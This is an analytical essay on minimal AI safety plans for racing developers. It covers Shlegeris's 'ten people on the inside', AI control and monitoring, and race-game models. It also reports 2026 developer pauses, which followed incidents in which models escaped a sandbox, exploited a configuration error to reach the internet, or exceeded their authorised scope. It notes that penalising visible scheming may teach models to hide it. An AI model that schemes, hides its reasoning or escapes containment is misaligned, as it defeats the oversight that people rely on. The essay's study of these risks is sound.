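The expensive items would also slow down an AI company that uses AI for its research, because chips that run a model less efficiently do less research. That matters even to a rich company, which might happily pay double to avoid losing a week. Hobbhahn counted a developer's own AI agents among the high-stakes uses, so the fivefold figure applies to them. On a fixed number of chips, agents that cost five times as much to run would need a year to do what they could otherwise do in about two and a half months. The actual delay would be smaller, since people still do part of the research and the company can buy more chips. Fivefold is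 also the most Hobbhahn would have a company accept, not his forecast. Even so, a company could use up its three months on this one measure.

The agreement about pausing has a different problem. Hobbhahn considered it the most important part of a safety culture, and he wanted leaders to look for evidence that would make them stop. Leaders who have ruled out a fourth month have already decided not to stop for long, whatever the evidence. The agreement might still do some good if the evidence changed their minds, but then they would no longer fit his assumption about them.

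Hobbhahn hopes to get a hundred years of safety work done in less than a year, which may also exceed the limit. If the company allowed only three months for the work, it would get at least 25 years' worth at the same rate. That would be a lot of research, but the company would have to stop well before the point at which he expected its next system to be trustworthy.

How much a company would have to improve its security depends on where it starts. One commenter on the post read Google's safety framework as implying protection below RAND's level 3. A former Google employee replied that the company's practice was much better than this reading suggested. Hobbhahn expected that a company could not carry out all the level 5 recommendations in two or three years. He also suspected that some important security measures take years to develop and don't feel urgent until it is too late to start. A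 developer in a great hurry is unlikely to have started work on such measures early.

A plan with such a mismatch can still be useful. The planner can drop the measure, find a cheaper version, or admit that the plan is for a more careful company. Hobbhahn suggested an exercise that would force this choice, in which planners set a safety budget, work out which measures fit within it, and estimate how much those measures would reduce the risk.

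### Ten employees and a small budget

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) tried something like this for a much less willing company. He began with four regimes, or levels of caution that a developer might show. In the "safety case" regime, developers are careful enough that the overall risk from AI would be minimal if they all behaved this way. He usually takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that the company's AI systems escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries fairly hard to get around the safeguards. He doubted that competition would allow this. In the second regime, a reasonable developer is too rushed to apply its safeguards carefully. In the third, a rushed and unreasonable developer is bad at safety work and unwilling to put much effort into it. The fourth is an existential war, in which the developer considers losing to its own AI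 no worse than losing to its enemy and should therefore take far greater risks.

He was most interested in a version of the third regime in which the company talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, while ten of its employees are very worried about it. These employees can start projects without much permission, as people often can at a start-up, but they have hardly any political influence. What little security they have comes from making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

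The ten must therefore choose measures that use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also put almost no burden on anyone else, because the company will undo any that make a colleague's job harder. The ten can use complicated methods as long as only their own team has to deal with the complications. Shlegeris saw this as a reason to work on control techniques, many of which one team can run by itself.

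Within these limits, the ten would have the same three jobs as at a responsible developer. They would gather evidence of the danger, put safeguards in place, and try to produce a model that people could reasonably trust with further work. The evidence might also win them more support. Outsiders could help by doing research that the ten can simply adopt. Shlegeris thought that if one irresponsible company is clearly ahead, its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize such research over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research that would benefit everyone to more careful companies.

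The plan passes the consistency check almost automatically because Shlegeris started from what the company would tolerate. Commenters argued about whether safety measures could still be useful if they had to use so few resources and be so unobtrusive.

Part of the discussion concerned the computing budget. One participant, evidently Greenblatt, said he had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure to 3% of the company's computing power. Ten researchers at a company with a thousand might expect 1%, but he thought they could get more because much of what they wanted, such as monitoring how staff use AI, would look sensible for other reasons too. Shah also started from 1% but went down to perhaps 0.3%, because safety staff aren't on the teams that need the most computing and the company would presumably value their work less than other researchers' work. Another commenter thought 3% was probably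 more than OpenAI had once promised its team for aligning superintelligence and then withdrawn. OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

At a hypothetical company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, 3% is $600 million and 0.3% is $60 million. Shah didn't think the difference mattered much, because he believed people could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

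Shah cared far more about the demand that measures burden nobody. In comments on *Ten people on the inside*, he wrote that almost no useful measures leave everyone else's work as easy as before, because companies' systems are complicated and have to satisfy many constraints. He later explained that he counted even having to ask a colleague for information as a burden. Another commenter agreed, adding that people in a fast-moving company finish something that barely works and move on, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. This matches what Shah has said about how hard it is to get changes into Gemini.

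Shlegeris replied that he was mostly thinking of models the company uses internally, and that Shah was generalizing too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah did concede that the ten could check the records of internal AI use after the fact, which would inconvenience some colleagues but probably not by much, and that they could add analyses the company wanted anyway. Another reader suggested measures that improve the product, such as catching users who trick a model into breaking its rules. Together, these suggestions leave the ten only a few measures to work with.

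A commenter named Zac objected to the measures and also said that Shlegeris far overestimated the ten people's influence. Shah partly agreed. He thought ten very well-chosen people might do something, but ten AGI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. Shlegeris conceded that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual in AI safety.

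The company could also make the team irrelevant without arguing with it. One comment, apparently by Shlegeris, describes three ways this could happen. The company might keep its departments so separate that the ten can't see the risky work. It might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it decides they are troublesome. Or, once AI does most of the research, a small trusted group might run the important project in secret. Shah replied to the first point that no company needs to obstruct information deliberately, because in a fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, information doesn't spread unless somebody works to spread it. Another commenter feared that an irresponsible company would stop the ten from publishing evidence of danger, or even from collecting it, though he also thought the company might dismiss evidence from outside.

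Shah's exception seems to me the most useful result of the exchange, but neither side pursued a difficulty with it. Reading the records takes few resources, so the ten can detect a problem on their own budget, but they can't respond to it without the company. If they find that a model has been sabotaging its tasks, somebody has to take the model out of use, which makes many people's work harder. The ten's value therefore depends on how the company behaves once it has clear evidence, which may be better than how it behaves beforehand.

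Shlegeris concluded that ten such people are much better than none. He usually advised safety staff not to leave a company that had very few of them, though this depended on their skills. He didn't apply this advice to Anthropic, where he thought many people would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. A reader pointed out that staff who had left may have known from working there that their efforts weren't succeeding.

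### When half a plan helps

At the company Shlegeris describes, the ten employees could adopt the probes and some of the monitoring from Hobbhahn's plan, and run tests for scheming. They couldn't make everyone else use less efficient reasoning or raise the whole company's security to level 4. Whether the parts they could adopt would provide a proportionate share of the plan's benefit depends on how its measures work together.

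Some measures back each other up. Suppose a monitor and a second safeguard each catch 80% of dangerous actions and fail independently. Either alone lets 20% through and both together let 4% through, so a company that adopts only one still gets most of the benefit. If both miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. Hobbhahn regretted that he had simply stacked measures, and wanted experiments to test, for example, whether monitors that read a model's output fail in the same cases as probes.

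With other measures, the failure of one can undo the rest. Security and alignment are partly like this in Hobbhahn's plan, because a thief who takes the weights can remove every safeguard. If the company has an 80% chance of keeping the weights safe and an 80% chance of keeping the model trustworthy, it has a 64% chance of doing both. If its chance of keeping the weights safe is only 10%, its chance of doing both falls to 8%, and even perfect work on the model by the ten employees could raise that only to 10%. Their work would still be worth something because it would prevent a disaster inside the company, but it would not prevent one that begins with the theft of the weights.

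Hobbhahn wrote as though leaving almost anything out of his first layer would very likely mean catastrophe. Shah objected that he found it hard to see how anyone could believe this without also believing that the complete plan would very likely fail. The arithmetic supports Shah. If five measures are all necessary and each has an 80% chance of working, all five work only about a third of the time. Someone confident in the full plan must think either that every measure is extremely reliable or that some can cover for others, in which case leaving one out isn't fatal. Shah even thought that a company without level 4 security might avoid catastrophe, if only by luck.

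Hobbhahn's reply, that he should have spoken of a risk beyond what humanity ought to accept, changes what "indispensable" means. Suppose the most anyone should accept is a 1% risk, and a company that adopts half the layer reduces its risk from 30% to 20%. The missing half is indispensable for making the risk acceptable, but the half the company adopted already saves lives in expectation. The argument for minimal plans requires only that they reduce risk, though a company would need to reach the 1% threshold to claim it was acting responsibly.

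A measure may also make things worse when others are missing, which neither a chain nor a set of backups allows for. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting more of the others may take it further from the best outcome it can still reach. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes a river. The monopoly produces too little, but this also limits the pollution. If the government breaks it up without doing anything about the waste, the new competitors will produce and pollute more, and people may end up worse off. If there were a tax on pollution, breaking up the monopoly would be a clear improvement.

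Hobbhahn mentions one such measure, which is punishing a model whenever it shows signs of scheming. The model may then scheme less, or it may get better at hiding it. If the developer has a separate, reliable way to detect hidden scheming, it can tell which has happened and adjust the training. Otherwise, it may destroy the only warning it had and then trust the model with more. The training costs little and makes the product look better, while good detection takes years of research, so a reckless company is likely to adopt only the training.

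Lipsey and Lancaster's result applies to safety measures only by analogy, since they aren't conditions of market efficiency, and it doesn't imply that partial measures usually do harm. It does show that an item on a good list isn't necessarily good on its own, so a planner should say which measures are safe to adopt alone. Unlike punishing visible scheming, checking records after the fact seems to be one of them, as long as the staff don't train the model to avoid whatever they catch.

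It may also be that only some companies adopt the plan. Suppose four companies each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 59%. If ten employees halve the risk at their company, the total falls to about 54%, so a reduction of ten percentage points at one company lowers the overall risk by about five. If their company is the only one capable of causing the catastrophe, the overall risk falls by the full ten percentage points.

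### Whether postponing a failure makes it worse

Even a measure that works as intended could do harm if it only postpones a failure until AI is more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue for this possibility in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling. She may die if she falls later, rather than just breaking a few bones now, so a friend who is sure of all this shouldn't give her the chalk.

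The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. If we take safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.
5. Therefore, we shouldn't take the safety measures.

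They use "failure" to mean, roughly, an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which reasonable-looking steps lead to a highly implausible conclusion, and ask readers which step to reject. They don't oppose safety in general. For example, the second and third premises don't apply to sterilising a scalpel, because that doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

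Defenders of minimal plans can't easily dismiss the third premise, because the race premise supports it. If the pace of development stays the same, a measure that delays the first failure by a year means that the failure will involve AI that has been developed for another year.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways out. Optimists deny that a failure has to occur. The philosophers reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because it only delays a worse one. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. And if people also use AI for protection, the balance between protection and harm will fluctuate, so harm will sooner or later outweigh protection for long enough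 to matter.

Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers think that the same difficulties apply, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. They add that mitigation may shift failures in time, or spread them out so that some come much later, when they would do the most damage. But they concede that fixing handles to the cliff, which the climber could hold as she went up and grab as she fell, might be a great idea even though she would climb higher. AI control, which limits what a scheming model can do, looks more like handles than chalk.

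Holists look beyond the first failure. Some say that people learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The philosophers answer that their reasoning applies afresh to every climb. Others say that the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the philosophers consider a dangerous bet. A third kind of holist imagines a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, everyone should save it, even though the first successful attack would then be the one on the town, which is fifteen times as large. The philosophers agree about the village but doubt that AI is similar. The loss of the village might have led the town to take precautions. They also think that nobody can be certain of a final AI catastrophe, since a superintelligent system might ignore people.

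That doubt doesn't contradict their first premise, because an event can kill 10,000 people without destroying humanity. But a reader may ask why the smaller failure should be certain when the larger one isn't. They call their main version of the argument non-deterministic, yet it still assumes that the failure will happen and allows uncertainty only about how bad it will be and what the measures will do.

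If failure isn't certain, a safety measure makes it less likely but may also make it worse. Let *p* be the probability of failure without the measure and *L* the number of deaths it would cause, and let *q* and *H* be the same quantities with the measure. The measure saves lives in expectation if *q* × *H* is less than *p* × *L*. It can't do so when both probabilities are 1 and *H* is larger than *L*, which is why the climber shouldn't get the chalk. But suppose the measure reduces the chance of failure from 40% to 20% and raises the deaths from 1 million to 1.5 million. Expected deaths then fall from 400,000 to 300,000. If failure with the measure would instead kill 3 million, expected deaths rise to 600,000. So the argument can still hold when failure is uncertain, but whether it does depends on the probabilities and death tolls.

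If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and end the danger, while the late one would kill 8 billion, a safety measure would have to make failure 800,000 times less likely to be worthwhile. But developers might well carry on after a disaster with 10,000 deaths, and then the larger catastrophe could still happen. In that case, the measure's value depends almost entirely on whether it would do more than the early disaster to make the later catastrophe less likely. The measure could be a mistake if the disaster would shock governments into strict regulation, but it is probably worth having if they would forget about the disaster within a year.

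How much a safety measure helps also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the chance of failure is 10% every year forever, failure is certain eventually, and halving the yearly chance only postpones it. If the dangerous period lasts five years, halving the yearly chance reduces the chance of any failure from about 41% to about 23%. Minimal plans are meant for a limited period like this, until automated researchers have made later systems trustworthy. Someone who thinks the period will never end has much more reason to worry about the chalk.

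In a footnote, the philosophers consider someone who supports safety measures because of a very small chance of avoiding catastrophe. They answer that aiming for a tiny bullseye makes little sense when the area around it becomes more and more dangerous, and that the possible damage will probably outgrow the expected benefit. That may be true when success is extremely unlikely, but they give no figures to support it. The argument is also weak against someone like Shlegeris, who put the chance of takeover under his plan at 10 to 20%.

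The argument still helps distinguish between safety measures. Training that removes a model's visible faults but leaves their cause in place may make a later failure worse, because the company will trust the model with more important work before discovering the problem. Tests and monitors that expose the cause can teach people what an early failure would, without the deaths, provided the company lets its ten worried employees tell somebody what they found.

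## Checking how far the race can be changed

Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would stop racing, and Shlegeris thought companies would probably do something even riskier than his plan. Events in 2026 allow a better check of these views than was possible when they wrote. Developers interrupted their training, chief executives asked for laws to slow them down, and the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers. But developers kept releasing new models, and no new law made anyone slow down. Whether this counts against the race premise depends on which part of the premise is meant.

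### Four claims in one premise

The race premise is about pace, but in discussion it tends to absorb neighbouring claims, until "the race will go on" can mean any of these:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI at some point.
2. They will build it at about the present pace.
3. Every developer able to compete will take part.
4. Developers will go on spending little on safety.

Evidence for one claim about the race may be very weak evidence for another. The potential profit from AI is a good reason to expect that somebody will build it, but it doesn't show whether that will take three years or ten. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts suspected that people worried about AI often miss this difference and treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

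A minimal plan depends on the four claims in different ways. If nobody ever builds advanced AI, nobody needs the plan, but few people on either side expect that. The pace matters much more. A one-year delay would leave the first claim true but give Hobbhahn's imaginary company a year instead of the three months he allowed it. If one developer drops out, the others may carry on just as fast, but they have one fewer rival to fear. A rich company can double its safety team without slowing down, so the claim about spending can be false while the other three are true.

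### Two games that both look like a race

Grace used simple games to ask why developers race. In the usual picture of an arms race, two sides, A and B, each decide whether to build. A side loses one unit by building, but if it builds alone, it takes everything the other side has, worth ten units. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
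| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gains nine by building. If B builds, A loses one by building too and ten by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by building whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built.

Grace then added a 50% chance that, if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and each side loses ten units. The results below are averages over destruction and survival.

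| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A would lose one unit on average by building, so A should hold back too. If B builds, A loses six by building and ten by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who run after a hare if they expect the others to leave.

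In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't stop the race, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Somebody has to change the payoffs, such as a government that shuts down any developer that breaks the rules. In a stag hunt, the race premise is true only while each side expects the other to race, so two developers could race for years and then stop without any change in what either wants. They would need a lot of trust, though, because with the numbers in the second table, A should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that B will.

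Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they would hate to lose. With Grace's numbers, they face a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and a stag hunt from there up to 90%. Above 90%, neither side would build even if the other did. Shlegeris's estimate of 10 to 20% would make it a prisoner's dilemma. But Grace made her numbers up, and she warned that the loss from extinction is far more than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction is ten times as bad as losing to the rival, rather than equally bad, the stag hunt begins at a risk of only about 8%.

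Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether a slowdown is possible, because one of them thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. In Shlegeris's regime of existential war, the developer believes this. The developer also acts on its own estimate of the danger, so a company that puts the risk at 1% has a reason to race even if the true figure is 50%. An alarming incident could raise that estimate and weaken the company's reason to race.

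Companies' statements don't show which game they are in. Both sides prefer mutual restraint in both tables, so an offer to slow down if everyone else does fits either one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026 and calls it a pledge that the company would never have to keep. Under a similar proposal summarised by Fudan University, well-funded laboratories in several countries would pause together and check on each other, since one that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The games differ in how a developer behaves once it knows that its rivals have stopped.

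### More teams, and more knowledge of each other

Real races have more than two entrants, and developers decide how careful to be as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

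A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Their safety level is then *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, which rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

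Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

The researchers were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If everybody's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions. This formalizes the idea that a developer can use its lead time to work on safety.

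Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the claim about safety spending depends on the claim about who takes part. If two developers merge or one leaves, those remaining will usually choose to be safer, even if they care no more about safety than before. The model can't support the claim that somebody will build AI, because it gives the teams no option of declining to build. It also doesn't include time, so it can't support any claim about the pace.

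Frontier developers today advertise their test scores, so they are closest to the case in which capabilities are public. Teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, but an inspector could tell developers whether a rival is keeping a promise, which is what they need to know in a stag hunt. The model therefore doesn't give developers a reason to refuse inspections. The difficulty is reporting on the promise without revealing the rival's capabilities.

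### How long developers have paused

Developers gave up some time in 2026, mostly a matter of weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. Axios put the pause at two weeks and said it covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood of those weeks to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that no developer had formally agreed to anything.

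OpenAI paused frontier model training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

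Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident had prompted it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei had also written in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June.

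| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | About four months, February to June |
| OpenAI | Training aimed at deployment | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra following on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |

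Someone who thinks the race can change will point out how large a sacrifice these weeks were. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks loses half of it. OpenAI and Anthropic waited without any law or agreement to protect them, which a simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict.

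Someone who thinks the race can't be changed will point out that every interruption of training was short. All of them would fit within the three months Hobbhahn allowed his imaginary company. OpenAI's pauses followed particular failures and ended once it had repaired them, not once researchers understood the model's goals. In September it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own environments, fixed the holes they found and resumed training. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

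Anthropic also lost less time to its delay than the dates suggest. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Amodei acknowledged, in a note to his essay, that smaller research runs were continuing and would make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. It still accepted that something had changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

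Companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and two more models on 9 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals that is not the best source for Google's release dates.

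These releases are weaker evidence than they look. A company that releases a model in November trained it earlier, so the release date is a poor guide to how fast it is training the next one. Anthropic's rivals also had little chance to respond to its restraint, because before 30 November they could have learned of it only from a risk warning in a prospectus. The following months will be a better test of whether developers are in a stag hunt, because Anthropic's rivals now know it has waited.

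In the same autumn as these pauses, METR published an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. The pauses may have kept progress from being even faster, but they haven't returned it to its earlier pace.

The evidence for change is stronger on safety spending. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and is reassigning more than a hundred other employees. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and trains sensitive models on isolated computers. A reader of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong thought these moves amounted to more than a delay. If they last, a planner should no longer assume that Anthropic will accept only measures that require almost no sacrifice, although its rivals may still do so.

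### Developers who ask others to slow them down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed it. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

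Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed almost at once, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios analysis.

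The second part of Amodei's essay, published with the news of the delay, was more specific. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, a government body could block the training or release of a dangerous model. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work.

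Unlike a single pause, such a rule would make developers wait with every generation of models. A developer that went through three generations in a year could face 180 to 270 days of waiting. It would lose fewer days of progress than that, because its staff and older models could keep working. But the rule would slow progress more as AI did more of the research, which is when short timelines are most worrying.

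On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise the limit in steps, after proving their safeguards for the next level. UA.News notes that the two didn't say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

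Amodei's plan has critics on both sides. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called it an attempt at regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain rules that they can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the call to slow down. Nvidia would receive fewer chip orders if companies built fewer new models. On the other side, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself, and that the standards it hopes they will copy are still woefully inadequate.

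Sacks may be right about who would benefit from a slowdown. As the journalist Reed Albergotti has suggested, a company whose models each cost more than the last has a financial reason to welcome a slower race. That motive may be selfish, but it makes a slowdown more feasible, and the race premise concerns what developers will do, whatever their reasons.

Competition law could prevent rival AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they all wanted to. Courts might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A joint slowdown may therefore need a law before it can begin, which gives developers a reason to appeal to governments beyond passing on responsibility. Whether the pace can be changed now depends heavily on what governments will accept.

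### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump has so far refused to slow AI down. On 29 September he and the leading American developers signed an accord at the White House on how the companies should police themselves. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so it barely changes the payoffs in the games. It could still matter in a stag hunt if it made the companies more confident in each other, but that would require someone to check whether they were keeping to it.

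A few days earlier, Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, neither of which sets any limits. They match closely, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and give warning of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve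 humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

On the same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation of superintelligence, or anything else that might control or restrain it, and would not allow it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* adds that he spoke of being careful with a few "bad elements" in a technology he described as almost entirely good. Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

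Sceptics of a deal have plenty of evidence. Three days before the meeting, the US government announced new export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, and China threatened countermeasures. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the talks mentioned chips. George Chen, a consultant interviewed for The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade. Bessent himself said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences over AI.

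All this makes a treaty on the pace of AI look distant, though it doesn't quite support the usual argument that America can't slow down because China never would. In November it was the American president who publicly ruled out restraint. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to propose them. The proposal may be insincere, since a country six to twelve months behind has much to gain from slowing the leader and loses nothing by urging coordination. The way to find out is to propose inspections that both countries would find inconvenient.

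Refusing a global treaty doesn't mean refusing every agreement. Trump has agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle about military decisions. None of these slows AI development, but each gives the two governments some practice in talking about it. I count them as weak evidence against the claim that the great powers can't cooperate on AI, and almost no evidence against the claim about pace.

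### The case for trying, and what a treaty would need

Grace complained in 2022 that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down without analysing the idea. She said they would spend a decade trying to design a godlike machine with perfect values, yet thought it unrealistic to persuade many people to wait. She had no firm view on any particular way of slowing AI, but thought the first guess about whether to try should be "probably". Above all, she wanted people to be as ambitious about slowing AI as they were about designing it to be safe.

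The same standard helps in assessing the words "whatever the planner does" in the race premise. One researcher is very unlikely to change the pace of AI, but one researcher's minimal plan is also very unlikely to decide whether an AI takes over. The planner counts that small chance at full value, so to be consistent, the planner must count a small chance of helping to slow the race in the same way.

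To show that restraint is ordinary, Grace listed valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide. Countries have come to avoid some of these technologies without a treaty. She also pointed out that quite minor obstacles can hold a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

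These examples show that people don't always develop a profitable technology as fast as they can. They are less useful for predicting what will happen with AI, because few of them involved a handful of rich companies whose progress was a few months apart, or governments that expected a decisive military advantage. Governments did expect such an advantage from nuclear weapons, and several countries built them.

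Grace also summarised the objections, many of them from the blogger Scott Alexander. One was that a campaign for caution would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. Others were that coordinating the whole world is very difficult, and that AI researchers might come to see safety advocates as enemies. The last objection looks weaker now that more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a statement about pacing their own work. The first fits events in 2026 better, since Anthropic delayed its next model while others carried on.

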